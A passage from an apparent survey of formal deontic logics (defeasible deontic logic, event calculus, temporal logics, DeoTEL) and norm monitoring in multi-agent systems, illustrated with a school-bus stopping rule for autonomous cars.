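Without a ranking, each rule blocks the other. The logic derives neither duty, so both moving and staying are weakly permitted. A program that uses only the derived duties could not distinguish this dilemma from an empty road with no norms. It would have to check separately whether applicable rules had blocked each other.

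*A Deontic Argumentation Framework Based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) presents a different form of the logic, in which derivations become arguments that can attack each other. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else intervenes, the logic neither accepts nor rejects their conclusions but labels them "undetermined".

Governatori and Mullins point out in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* that the reasoner may still need to know whether the disputed action is permitted, because other norms can depend on that. For example, another norm might require drivers to signal if they are permitted to proceed. In the 2012 version of DDL, only an explicit permission triggers such a norm, so car A would have no duty to signal. DDL's designers mention that a small change to the definition would let weak permissions trigger it too.

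### When the facts are in dispute

Rules can also conflict about facts. Suppose that car B's map shows a barrier but its camera shows an open road, and the engineer has not ranked the two sources. This adds two rules to the school-bus theory:

- e1: the map shows a barrier ⇒C there is a barrier
- e2: the camera shows an open road ⇒C there is no barrier

The logic cannot establish the barrier or its absence. What happens next depends on how the logic treats n2, the exception for separate roadways.

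**Ambiguity blocking.** The logic treats the barrier as refuted and discards n2. Nothing else opposes n1, so B must stop.

Under **ambiguity propagation**, the barrier still has some support from e1, so n2 can still block n1. The logic can derive neither a duty to stop nor an explicit permission to drive on.

The proof conditions given earlier use ambiguity blocking, which leads to the safer result here but not always. If two cameras disagree about whether the red lights are on, neither variant can establish the activation condition, so neither yields a duty to stop. To make the car stop when in doubt, an engineer must either rank the camera that reports red lights above the other or add a norm for doubtful signals.

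In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) argue that one legal case may need both ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation. In their example, two equally reliable pieces of evidence disagree about whether a defendant was responsible, and the law presumes innocence. Under ambiguity blocking, the case for guilt is discarded and a verdict of not guilty follows. Under ambiguity propagation, no verdict follows, which they consider closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

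Suppose the state owes compensation to anyone found innocent, but otherwise owes nothing. Applying ambiguity blocking to every condition would award compensation even though the evidence of responsibility still stands. Applying ambiguity propagation to every condition would leave compensation undecided. Governatori and Maher therefore label individual conditions with the standard of proof they require. The compensation rule can then require proof of innocence beyond reasonable doubt, and since this has not been shown, the state owes nothing.

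### Speed and working provers

Governatori and colleagues proved that a program can compute every conclusion of a DDL theory in linear time. Doubling the size of the theory, measured by its rules and the statements in them, roughly doubles the work. This result applies to theories without variables. A rule about "any car and any bus" stands for one rule for each pair, so 20 cars and 3 buses turn it into 60 rules.

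SPINdle, a prover written in Java, implements several variants of defeasible logic. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues compared it with their own prover, Houdini, in *Houdini (unchained)* (2022), using 500 randomly generated theories with 1,000 to 10,000 rules. For the largest theories, with 10,000 rules and 40 conditions per rule, Houdini took 0.67 seconds on average, including loading, and SPINdle took 1.17 seconds. Houdini used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much memory as SPINdle.

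These theories contained no obligations, because that version of Houdini handled only plain defeasible logic. Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues, in *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, describe a later version that handles DDL. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to using DDL.

### Penalties instead of a ranking

Answer set programming takes a different approach. A programmer writes rules, and a solver finds consistent sets of statements that satisfy them, called answer sets. Hatschka and colleagues express norms as weak constraints, which an answer set may break at a cost. In their notation, the duty to stop could look like this:

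:~ −O(stop), signal, not separate. [1:2]

This imposes a penalty of 1 at level 2 if the visual signal is on, there is no evidence of a separate roadway, and stopping is not obligatory. The solver minimizes penalties level by level, from the highest down. Each obligation or prohibition also carries a penalty of 1 at level 1, so the solver does not introduce unnecessary ones.

People state which norms are more important than others, and a procedure converts these rankings into numbered levels. Norms that outrank no others get level 2. The procedure sets them aside, gives level 3 to the norms that outrank none of the remaining ones, and repeats until every norm has a level.

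Penalties at the same level add up, so three minor duties can together equal one major duty. DDL cannot express this because its superiority relation compares rules only in pairs. If n3 and n4 have equal penalties in the ambulance case, the solver finds two equally good answer sets, one requiring the car to stay and the other requiring it to move, whereas DDL derives neither duty.

A drawback of the encoding is that it excludes any answer set in which an action is obligatory but the agent does not take it. Once car B has driven past the bus, no answer set can contain the duty to stop, and only the penalty indicates that the duty existed. In DDL, the duty remains derivable after the violation.

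In a test with the video game Pac-Man where the norms banned eating ghosts, the answer-set version averaged 6.7 seconds and a SPINdle-based version averaged 10.1. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that some duties are awkward to encode, such as keeping a child dry, which may require action against many indirect causes. They also note that their method makes all obligations comparable, even where a legal system might not.

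### Settling conflicts by scope and recency

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes an agent that learns norms from what a person tells it over time, such as "do not share my medical records" and later "you may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking". The agent resolves conflicts by comparing the actions the norms cover and the order in which they were given, so it doesn't need a ranking supplied by hand.

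| Norms that the person has stated | Result |
|---|---|
| A prohibition, then a permission of equal or narrower scope | The permission creates an exception |
| A permission, then a prohibition of equal or broader scope | The prohibition cancels the permission |
| A permission and a narrower prohibition, in either order | The prohibition creates an exception |
| A permission and a prohibition that overlap only in part, in either order | The prohibition wins where they overlap |

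The agent checks these norms before carrying out a plan. It treats an obligation merely as a permission, because the norms can block a plan but cannot start one. The method could therefore prevent a car from passing a bus, but a duty to stop would not by itself make the car brake.

The designers must also choose what the agent assumes when no norm settles the matter. Under "prohibitive closure", everything is forbidden unless a norm permits it, and under "permissive closure", everything is permitted unless a norm forbids it. Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts such as sharing personal data and permissive closure for simple acts such as walking.

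This choice matters for the school-bus rule. Section 545.066 ends the ban on proceeding but does not grant permission to leave, so under prohibitive closure, car A would have to stay where it was after the red lights went off until some other norm permitted it to drive.

Olson and colleagues tested their method with SocialBot, an agent that chats with users in Microsoft Teams. They wrote 1,536 artificial dialogues to cover all the kinds of norm conflict in their scheme. In each dialogue, a user stated two preferences and two privacy norms, then another user asked about the preferences. For example, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. The norms only partly overlap, because one names a person and the other names a drink. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should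 decline to answer.

SocialBot gave the correct answer in all 1,536 dialogues. This shows that the program carries out its rules correctly, from reading the sentences to choosing a reply. It is weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean, because the researchers decided which answers were correct, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, Plato might well have wanted Socrates to hear about the juice. The test also covered only one type of action, sharing preferences, and the agent never had to weigh one person's norms against another's.

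### Who supplies the ranking?

One objection to DDL is that it leaves the difficult part, deciding which norm prevails, to the programmer. The entry n2 > n1 already encodes the decision that the exception wins, and the logic only applies it. The usual reply is that general principles can supply the ranking. Three common candidates are specificity, recency and the authority behind each norm, and the ambulance case tests all three.

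Antoniou and colleagues note that a program can sometimes compute superiority from specificity, using a diagram that shows which categories contain others. Penguins are birds, so a rule about penguins overrides one about birds. But neither the bus rule nor the ambulance rule is a special case of the other, so specificity can't rank them. It can't even rank n2 above n1 as written, because n2's only condition is the separate roadway. The programmer would have to repeat n1's conditions in n2 for a program to recognize n2 as more specific.

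**Recency.** The legislature last amended the bus section in 2013 and the ambulance section in 2023, so under this principle car A must move. But an amendment may have nothing to do with the conflict. If the legislature raised the fine for passing a school bus next year, the bus rule would become the newer one and car A would have to stay. Recency is more convincing when one person gives successive instructions, as in SocialBot, because a later instruction often shows a change of mind. Even there, a later ban can cancel an earlier exception to it, because Olson and colleagues compare the scope of the actions, not of the circumstances. This would happen if an engineer entered "you may pass when there is a barrier" before "do not pass a stopped school bus", since both norms concern the same action.

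**Authority** doesn't rank the two duties, because both come from the same code. It would help if a police officer gave the driver a direction. Section 545.156 requires drivers to pull over "unless otherwise directed by a police officer", so the legislature has already ranked an officer's direction above that duty.

The principles can also conflict. If a person gives a narrow permission and later a broad prohibition, specificity favors the permission and recency favors the prohibition. Olson and colleagues let the prohibition win, which is a design choice. Ranking a few principles is still less work than ranking norms individually. A set of 100 norms has 4,950 pairs, although only the pairs that can conflict need a ranking.

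Someone must still decide which norm prevails when a theory has no superiority relation. Governatori and colleagues note in their argumentation paper that one can rewrite any DDL theory without this ranking and still derive the same conclusions. The decision is then written into the rules, as when a programmer adds "unless there is a barrier" to the conditions of n1. A separate ranking at least lets a lawyer check the decision without reading every rule.

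## How does an obligation start, persist and end over time?

Defeasible deontic logic derives duties from a fixed list of facts, so it can't by itself track a duty from start to end. Logics that represent time can, but their users must first decide what kind of duty each norm creates.

### Stopping once and staying stopped

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish three types of obligation:

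- A **punctual** obligation requires something at the very moment it arises.
- A **maintenance** obligation requires something to stay true at every moment until an end point. A person can violate it at any of those moments.
- An **achievement** obligation requires something to happen at least once before a deadline. A person violates it only by letting the deadline pass.

The school-bus rule combines two of these types. "Shall stop before reaching the school bus" is an achievement obligation whose deadline is the moment the car reaches the bus. "May not proceed until" is a maintenance obligation. At 14 seconds in the timeline, car A fulfills the duty to stop, but it can violate the ban on proceeding at any time until the red lights go off at 43 seconds. A program that recorded only "stop for the bus" would mark the norm as fulfilled once the car stopped and then let it drive on.

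Achievement obligations need deadlines. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) gives the example of a seller who must hand a receipt to anyone who pays. Without a deadline, the seller can always promise to do it later and never violate the norm. A deadline may be a length of time, such as one day, or an event, such as the buyer leaving the store.

Some obligations remain in force after their deadlines pass. In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (2007), Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues classify deadlines by four features: whether the norm is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achievement or maintenance, whether it carries an explicit sanction, and whether it persists after the deadline. They consider nine of the 16 combinations meaningful. The table shows four of their examples and the two parts of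 the school-bus rule.

| Norm | Type | After the deadline or end point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice within 30 days | Achievement obligation | The customer must still pay |
| Deliver a wedding cake before the wedding | Achievement obligation | The duty ends, because the guests no longer need the cake |
| Keep a positive bank balance for 30 days | Maintenance obligation | The duty ends |
| Return a product within 30 days | Achievement permission | The right ends |
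| Stop before reaching the school bus | Achievement obligation | The duty ends, because the driver can no longer fulfill it |
| Do not proceed until the bus moves, its driver signals or its lights go off | Maintenance obligation | The duty ends |

### Duties that need their condition to continue

Obligations also differ in whether they outlast the situation that triggers them. Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues give an example of each kind in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*. A visitor's duty not to speak loudly in a church is co-occurrent, meaning it holds only while the visitor is there. A driver's duty to pay for the damage from a car crash is persistent, meaning it continues after the crash until something terminates it, such as payment.

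The statute's "until" calls for a persistent duty not to proceed, which ends for good when the bus driver waves the car on. The ban looks co-occurrent because it usually lasts as long as the red lights flash. But if the driver waves car A on at 30 seconds with the lights still flashing, a co-occurrent rule, "while the lights are on, a stopped car must not proceed", would impose the ban again a moment later.

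The duty to stop fits the co-occurrent pattern better, because the statute attaches it to the time "when the bus is operating a visual signal". If the duty were encoded as persistent, with no further condition for ending it, a car still 200 meters away when the lights go off would have to stop for a bus whose lights are off.

A condition that continues can also trigger the same norm repeatedly. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of an alarm that requires everyone to leave a building within 10 minutes. The deadline should not keep moving while the alarm rings. But if someone announces "leave within 10 minutes" and repeats it two minutes later, the deadline arguably becomes two minutes later. They therefore let an engineer specify either that one application of a norm blocks later ones, as with the alarm, or that a later application cancels the duty created by an earlier one, as with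 the announcement.

Under the school-bus rule, a car must stop when the bus's lights are flashing, but the bus driver may then wave it past. If the flashing lights create a new duty to stop at every moment, car A comes under another duty just after fulfilling the first, and violates it by driving past with permission. One stop should therefore block further duties to stop for the same bus, but something has to lift the block before the bus makes its next stop.

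### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986 as a way to represent events and their effects in logic programs. It treats a duty like any other state of affairs that events can switch on and off. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents' *Event Calculus*, a textbook section, defines its two basic relations:

- initiates(e, f, t): event e makes f true at time t.
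- terminates(e, f, t): event e makes f no longer true at time t.

A third relation, holdsAt(f, t), gives the state of affairs at a chosen time. In a common version of the calculus, holdsAt(f, t) is true under two conditions:

1. Some event before t initiated f.
2. No event between that one and t terminated f.

The program checks the second condition by searching its record for a terminating event. If it finds none, it treats f as still holding. This assumption, known as inertia, saves the programmer from listing everything an event leaves unchanged.

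For a driver d on an undivided road, one can write the school-bus rule as follows:

- The red lights coming on initiates "d must stop", if the bus has halted for a student and d is approaching.
- d stopping terminates "d must stop" and initiates "d must not proceed".
- The red lights going off terminates both duties, and so does the bus moving.
- The bus driver waving to d terminates "d must not proceed".
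- d reaching the bus while "d must stop" holds terminates that duty and initiates "d has violated the norm".

| Time (seconds) | Event | Effect | Duties just afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The amber lights come on | None | None |
| 8 | The bus halts | Initiates "the bus has halted for a student" | None |
| 10 | The red lights come on | Initiates the duty to stop for A and B | A must stop; B must stop |
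| 14 | A stops | Terminates A's duty to stop; initiates A's ban on proceeding | A must not proceed; B must stop |
| 22 | B reaches and passes the bus | Terminates B's duty to stop; initiates B's violation | A must not proceed |
| 40 | The stop arm retracts | None | A must not proceed |
| 43 | The red lights go off | Terminates A's ban | None |
| 46 | The bus moves | No duty left to terminate | None |

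To find out whether A must wait at 42 seconds, the program looks for an earlier event that initiated the ban and finds A's stop at 14. It then checks the events between 14 and 42. Neither B's passing nor the arm's retraction terminates the ban, so it still holds. At 44 seconds, the same search finds that the lights went off at 43, which terminated the ban, so A no longer has to wait.

These rules miss cars that start approaching after the lights come on. Suppose car C turns onto the road at 30 seconds. The lights came on 20 seconds earlier, when C was not approaching, so no event initiates a duty for C. The activation condition has three parts (the bus has halted for a student, its lights are on, the car is approaching), and any of them can become true last, so the programmer needs an initiating rule for each.

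Deadlines require similar care because, as Riveret, Rotolo and Governatori point out in *Interaction between Normative Systems and Cognitive Agents in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, some properties end at a certain time without any external event. In the event calculus, a programmer can handle this by adding an artificial event such as "day 30 ends". Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, found shortcomings in how the calculus represents obligations and proposed an extension to cover the different types. As the rules above show, the basic calculus has no built-in notion of violation, so the programmer has to define one for each norm.

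### Adding times to defeasible rules

Temporalised defeasible logic keeps the rules, defeaters and superiority relation of DDL but attaches times to statements. For example, OBL pay:[0,30] means the duty to pay holds from day 0 to day 30. Two rules conflict only if their conclusions overlap in time, so a ban on Monday does not conflict with a permission on Tuesday.

Governatori and colleagues build deadlines from small rules, which one can paraphrase like this for an invoice:

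- **Start:** if the customer receives the invoice on day t, the duty to pay holds from day t onward.
- **End:** if the customer pays on a day when the duty holds, a defeater blocks the duty on the next day.
- **Violation:** if the duty still holds 31 days after receipt, the customer has violated the norm.
- **Sanction:** if the customer has violated the norm, a duty to pay a fine begins.

A customer who receives the invoice on day 0 and pays on day 20 should have no duty from day 21 and no violation on day 31. If the customer doesn't pay, the original duty and the duty to pay a fine both hold from day 31.

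Read literally, the defeater in the ending rule blocks the duty only on day 21. The starting rule still applies on day 22, when nothing blocks it, so the duty returns. The defeater should be corrected to cover day 21 and every later day.

In the template of Governatori and colleagues, a maintenance obligation cannot be derived until its end time is known, because the end time is one of the rule's conditions. If the duty starts at t and the end point occurs at t′, the duty holds from t to t′. This works for a bank account with a fixed 30-day period, or for an auditor with a complete log. But at 20 seconds, nobody knows that the bus's lights will go off at 43, so a car using this template could not derive the ban while it is waiting. A programmer could avoid this by starting the ban without an end time and adding a defeater that blocks it once the lights go off.

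Riveret and colleagues also distinguish conditions that must hold throughout an interval from conditions that must hold at least once during it. For example, a tax rule may apply if a person's income exceeds a threshold at any point between March and June.

### When a rule is in force and when it applies

A rule has its own date, separate from the dates of its condition and conclusion. Governatori and colleagues write a dated rule as (a:t ⇒ b:t′):t″, where the condition a holds at t, the conclusion b holds at t′, and the rule is in force at t″. These times can be far apart. In an example from Riveret and colleagues, a rule in force since 1970 sets the age of adulthood at 18. Bob was born in 1960, so anyone applying the law in 1970 could already conclude that he would be an adult from 1978.

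*Changing Legal Systems*, by Governatori and Rotolo, uses a hypothetical tax law to show why a program has to keep the time when a rule is in force separate from the time to which its tax rate applies. From January 1, a rule sets the top tax rate on February 28 at 50% for people whose income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 by January 31. A salary payment on January 4 takes an employee over the threshold. On February 15, the legislature lowers the rate to 30%. The employee's top rate is 50% if she files on January 20 and 30% if she files after February 15. The rates differ because the rule in force has changed, although her income and the date to which the rate applies are the same in both cases.

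The ranking between rules can also depend on the date. In January 2007, residents of South East Queensland could water their gardens on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays if their house number was odd, and on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays if it was even. Otherwise watering was forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo encode this with one ban and two permissions whose ranking depends on the day. On Tuesday the permission for odd-numbered houses outranks the ban, and on Monday the ban outranks both permissions. One could instead write the days into the conditions of the permissions.

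### Abrogation and annulment

Abrogation normally ends a norm from that point on and leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment is retroactive, so it cancels those effects too.

A companion paper by Governatori and Rotolo gives an example in which this difference decides who gets a house. In 2006, one norm classifies people with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another lets needy people live in council houses for free. In 2007, the legislature removes the 5,000-euro norm, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and grants needy people medical aid. Consider a tenant who earns 4,000 euros:

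- If the removal is an annulment, the tenant was never needy in the eyes of the law, and the right to the house disappears.
- If it is an abrogation, jurists may argue that the tenant keeps the house. But the status "needy" should not carry over into 2007, because the tenant would then also qualify for medical aid.

Abrogation can therefore end a direct effect while preserving the indirect effect that came from it, in this case the house. A program that only deleted the old norm could not represent this.

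A simple way to annul a norm is to delete its conclusion and everything that follows from it, but this can delete too much. Suppose another norm gives the tenant a free house because of a disability. The method would still delete the right to the house because it follows from being needy, even though the disability gives the tenant a valid claim.

Governatori and Rotolo solve this by storing the legal system as a series of versions, each with its own timeline. The 2007 version can retroactively treat the tenant as not needy in 2006, while the 2006 version stays unchanged. To annul a norm, the program marks each conclusion that depended on it as annulled, unless an independent rule still supports that conclusion. To abrogate a norm, it disables the rule in the new version but lets conclusions from the old version carry over.

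A legislature can also change a norm without removing it. In the paper on norm modifications, substitution replaces a norm's condition or conclusion, and derogation adds an exception. If Italy's tax rate is 30%, a derogation could set it at 25% for residents of Emilia-Romagna. This requires adding one rule that sets the 25% rate for these residents and another, a defeater, that blocks the 30% rate for them. Modifications can conflict, as when one law annuls a rule and another amends it at the same time.

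### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes time as a sequence of states, such as one state for each second of the timeline. Its formulas use four main operators:

| Formula | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ○p | Next p | p is true in the next state |
| □p | Always p | p is true now and in every later state |
| ◊p | Eventually p | p is true now or in some later state |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that |

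Let h stand for "the car has just stopped for the bus", g for "the car proceeds" and e for "one of the three termination conditions is met". A first attempt at the ban on proceeding is □(h → (¬g U e)), which means that whenever the car has just stopped for the bus, it does not proceed until a termination condition is met. However, U also requires e to become true eventually. If the bus breaks down with its lights stuck on, a driver who waits forever makes the formula false despite having done nothing wrong.

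LTL also describes only what happens, so it needs an operator, O, for what ought to happen. Putting O in front of a whole temporal formula, as in "it is obligatory that the customer pays by the end of January", causes a problem because paying by the end of January implies paying by the end of February and by every later date. As Soldà and colleagues explain, a customer who pays on time would then fulfill countless duties that nobody had stated, and one who never pays would violate them all. A program could no longer count violations. This is a version of Ross's paradox.

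### DeoTEL and its repeater

Soldà and colleagues avoid this problem in DeoTEL, a logic that combines LTL's operators with obligations and the default reasoning of answer set programming. Instead of making a temporal formula obligatory, DeoTEL places simple obligations in individual states and uses a template called a repeater to carry them forward. A repeater Rep_S(α) has a content α and a set S of stopping conditions. Two rules govern it:

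1. In every state where the repeater is active, α holds.
2. If the repeater is active and no condition in S is true, it is also active in the next state, unless another rule cancels it there.

Maintenance and achievement obligations then differ only in what they repeat and when they stop. Let l be what the norm requires and δ the deadline:

- Maintenance: M_δ(l) = Rep_{δ}(O l). The duty O l holds in every state up to the deadline.
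- Achievement: A_δ(l) = Rep_{δ, l}((δ ∨ l) → O l). The duty O l appears only once, either when someone fulfills it or when the deadline arrives.

In the timeline, the red lights activate an achievement repeater for each car at 10 seconds, where l is "the car stops" and δ is "the car reaches the bus". Car A stops at 14 seconds, so the duty appears in that state and A fulfills it. Car B reaches the bus at 22 seconds without stopping, so the duty appears there and B violates it. Under a further norm, this violation can create a duty to pay a fine by a certain date. At 12 seconds, while A is still braking, there is no violation in DeoTEL, whereas the reparation chain in DDL would wrongly have fined A already.

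The drawback is that at 12 seconds DeoTEL does not derive the duty O(stop) either. A program that checked only the obligations in the current state would have no basis for continuing to brake, so it has to check the active repeaters as well.

The ban on proceeding is represented by a repeater with three stopping conditions, which starts when A stops. The repeater keeps the ban in force through the state at 43 seconds, when the lights go off, and A may leave at 44. If A creeps forward at 20 seconds, A violates the ban in that state, but the repeater continues and A must still wait at 21.

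**Cancellation** lets a separate norm end a duty that is still in force. Soldà and colleagues give the example of a person who must quarantine from a positive test until a negative one. If the lockdown ends first, another norm cancels the repeater, and the duty stops in that same state. Similarly, if an engineer wrote a norm that cancels the ban when the lights go off, instead of making that event a stopping condition, A could leave at 43 seconds, one state earlier. But if one norm activates a repeater in the same state in which another cancels it, the two contradict each other and the theory has no model, so the engineer has to write norms that prevent this.

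DeoTEL can also express exceptions. A defeasible obligation holds unless a rule explicitly permits the opposite. For example, a rule can permit a driver not to stop when a barrier separates the roadways. Such a permission can have its own duration. In the quarantine example, the person may go outside during an emergency, but must stay inside again once it is resolved.

Duties with deadlines can conflict when the deadline arrives. Suppose a person in quarantine must report it before testing negative, but anyone who breaks quarantine must not report being in it. A person who delays the report and then breaks quarantine faces both duties when the negative test arrives. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL relaxes this restriction and allows both duties once it is settled whether the person has reported, because the person has then violated one of them. The same relaxation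 handles the gentle murder puzzle.

### What the approaches cost

This expressive power makes DeoTEL hard to compute. Deciding whether an arbitrary theory has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the theory. Soldà and colleagues identify a fragment for which the problem is PSPACE-complete, so memory grows only polynomially, although the running time may still grow exponentially. In this fragment, what is true now cannot depend on the future, rules contain no "or" in their conclusions, and no statement may support itself through a circle of rules. A program can translate such a theory into an LTL formula of manageable size. The fragment covers all the examples in their paper, as well as classical planning problems in which norms restrict the actions.

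The approaches also differ in whether an engineer can run them today. Wikipedia's *Event calculus* lists several tools besides Prolog, including the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner and the Reactive Event Calculus. For temporalised defeasible logic, Soldà and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had implemented a theorem prover. They showed how to translate DeoTEL for telingo, an existing solver for temporal answer set programs, but left their own implementation to future work.

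| Approach | Main benefit | Main cost | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event calculus | Traces each duty to the events that started and ended it | The programmer must define violations and deadlines for each norm | Several |
| Temporalised defeasible logic | Handles exceptions, rankings and changes to the rules themselves | Dates on statements, rules and versions make derivations complicated | No prover as of 2025 |
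| LTL | Expresses order and duration compactly | Has no built-in obligations or exceptions | Established model checkers |
| DeoTEL | Combines deadlines, exceptions, cancellation and conflicting duties | Expensive in the general case; covers a single agent | Translation for telingo |

The event calculus is probably enough for a car at a bus stop, because the rule has few exceptions and the car only has to track its current duties. A tax office that reopens old cases needs temporalised defeasible logic, which keeps separate dates, but it would have to build much of the software itself.

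## How do multi-agent systems track which norms are in force?

A single car only has to keep track of its own duties, but a busy street has many cars and buses, which may run software from different companies. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) defines a normative multi-agent system as a group of autonomous programs regulated by an explicit, formal set of norms. The agents can still break the norms, so the system also needs ways to detect violations and respond to them.

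Designers often keep the norms in a separate component outside the agents, because they may have no access to the agents' code, especially in open systems that anyone's agent can join. A separate component also lets them change a norm once instead of in every agent. Its norm monitor observes events and records which norms are active, fulfilled or violated. Yan and colleagues argue that central control becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems, and prefer agents that supervise each other. But Criado and Such (2015) point out in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that every agent's programmer then has to build in the monitoring.

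### A norm as a record

The component typically stores each norm as a tuple, a record with a fixed list of fields. The school-bus rule needs two:

| Field | Duty to stop | Ban on proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Driver d | Driver d |
| Modality | Obligation | Prohibition |
| Content | d stops | d proceeds |
| Activation | d approaches bus b, b has stopped for a student, and b's visual signal is on | d has stopped for b |
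| Termination | d reaches b, or b's visual signal goes off | b moves, b's driver signals d, or b's visual signal goes off |
| Sanction | Fine of $500 to $1,250 | Fine of $500 to $1,250 |

The termination field for the duty to stop mixes two kinds of ending. A driver who reaches the bus without stopping has violated the duty, but if the lights go off first, the duty lapses and nobody has done anything wrong. The language that Yan and colleagues use keeps these apart by writing obligation(a, m, g, d), where a is the agent, m a condition that must keep holding, g what the agent must bring about, and d the deadline. The obligation then has this life cycle:

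- **Inactive:** the activation condition has not yet come true.
- **Active:** it has come true, and the obligation has not yet ended.
- **Fulfilled:** g came true before d.
- **Violated:** d came true before g.
- **Expired:** m became false before either of them came true.

Yan and colleagues also call the last state "inactive", but a separate name distinguishes a duty that has lapsed from one that never began. In the timeline, car A fulfills its duty to stop and car B violates its own. If a third car is still far away when the lights go off, its duty expires. Without an expired state, the monitor would have to record the third car as either complying with its duty or violating it.

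In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) define violations over a recorded sequence of states:

- A driver violates a prohibition if its condition is true at some moment i, the forbidden state is true at i or a later moment j, and the deadline is true at no moment strictly between them.
- A driver violates an obligation if its condition is true at i, the deadline is true at i or a later moment j, and the required state is true at no moment from i to j.

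A program can run both checks in time proportional to the length of the record. It also needs a rule for what happens to a norm after a violation. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018), an activated norm ends as soon as someone violates it. Under that rule, if car A crept forward at 20 seconds, the ban would end and A could drive off with only one violation. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) proposes a logic that can represent repeated violations of the same norm.

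A fixed sanction field is also rather crude, because the right sanction may depend on the circumstances. Yan and colleagues therefore write sanctions as separate rules with their own conditions. In their example, Alice is fined for missing a three-second deadline unless she is in an emergency. Another norm obliges Bob to collect the fine within two seconds, and if he fails, a further rule calls for his removal from the system.

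### One norm, many instances

Suppose two school buses stand one behind the other with their red lights on, and car A has stopped before reaching either. The rear bus turns its lights off at 43 seconds and the front bus at 70. A monitor that stored only one entry, "A must not proceed", would delete it at 43 seconds and let A pass the front bus while its lights were still on. The monitor therefore needs two norm instances, one for each pair of car and bus, that can end separately. If the rear bus's driver waved A on, that would also end only the instance for that bus.

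Norm instances also distinguish debts incurred under the same norm. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) uses a norm for Milan's restricted traffic zone that requires anyone who drives in between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. to pay €6 within 24 hours. A driver who enters at 8 a.m. and again at 6 p.m. has two debts with different deadlines. The encoded norm requires each payment to name the entry it is for, so one payment cannot settle both debts.

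Some instances bind more than one person. Fornara and colleagues also discuss a rule that Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. Each new DVD creates one instance, which covers all borrowers and can be violated many times.

### Detecting that nothing happened

A monitor can record a payment when it occurs, but no event marks a failure to pay. Fornara and colleagues describe events in OWL, a standard language for representing knowledge on the web. OWL makes an open-world assumption, meaning that a missing statement may be true or false, so a missing payment record does not prove that a driver hasn't paid.

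Their solution translates each norm into three if-then rules. When a car enters the zone, the first rule creates the instance and calculates its deadline. The second marks the instance as fulfilled if a matching payment arrives in time. When the deadline passes, the third marks it as violated if it is still unfulfilled.

Exceptions are extra rules with higher priority, so nobody has to edit a norm while agents are relying on it. Fornara and colleagues distinguish three types by the event that triggers them:

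| What triggers the exception | Their example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The event that would activate the norm | An ambulance enters the Milan zone | The system creates no debt |
| The action that the norm regulates | A schoolteacher borrows a new DVD | The loan does not count as a violation |
| Some other event | A fire breaks out in the home of someone who must quarantine | Leaving does not count as a violation |

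A barrier between the roadways belongs in the first row because it prevents the duty to stop from arising. Fornara and colleagues tested the design with a Java prototype, but they translated the norms into the prototype's rules by hand.

### Remembering more than the current scene

The bus driver's wave permanently ends the ban on car A, even while the red lights keep flashing. If the driver waves at 30 seconds and A hesitates, the scene at 31 seconds is the same as at 29 seconds, but the ban applied only at 29. A static normative system cannot represent this difference because it determines which actions are forbidden from the current state alone.

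Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, add a memory. Their dynamic normative system has four parts:

- Q is a set of normative states.
- q₀ is the normative state at the start.
- δₙ(s, q) gives the joint actions (one action per agent) that are forbidden when the world is in state s and the normative state is q.
- δᵤ(q, s) gives the next normative state when the old one is q and the world has just entered state s.

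Two normative states, "held" and "released", are enough to represent car A's ban on proceeding. In "held", δₙ forbids A to proceed whenever A is waiting at a stopped bus with its red lights on, while in "released" it forbids nothing. The update function δᵤ switches from "held" to "released" when the bus driver waves to A, and back to "held" when the red lights are off.

| Time (seconds) | World | Normative state | Forbidden to A |
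|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | A has stopped; the red lights are on | Held | Proceeding |
| 30 | The bus driver waves to A | Released | Nothing |
| 31 | The wave is over; the red lights are still on | Released | Nothing |
| 43 | The red lights are off | Held | Nothing |
| 95 | A has stopped for the same bus at its next stop | Held | Proceeding |

One could instead keep the system static and add "the driver has waved A on" to the description of the world, which would then hold that memory mixed in with the physical facts.

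If the description of the world is fixed, there are goals that no static system can achieve. Huang and colleagues prove this with an example in which a producer can serve one customer per round and two customers keep asking for the same product. A static system can forbid serving the first customer, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. Under either ban, one customer is never served, and with no ban the producer may serve the same customer forever. A system that alternates between two normative states, "serve customer 1" and "serve customer 2", guarantees that both get served.

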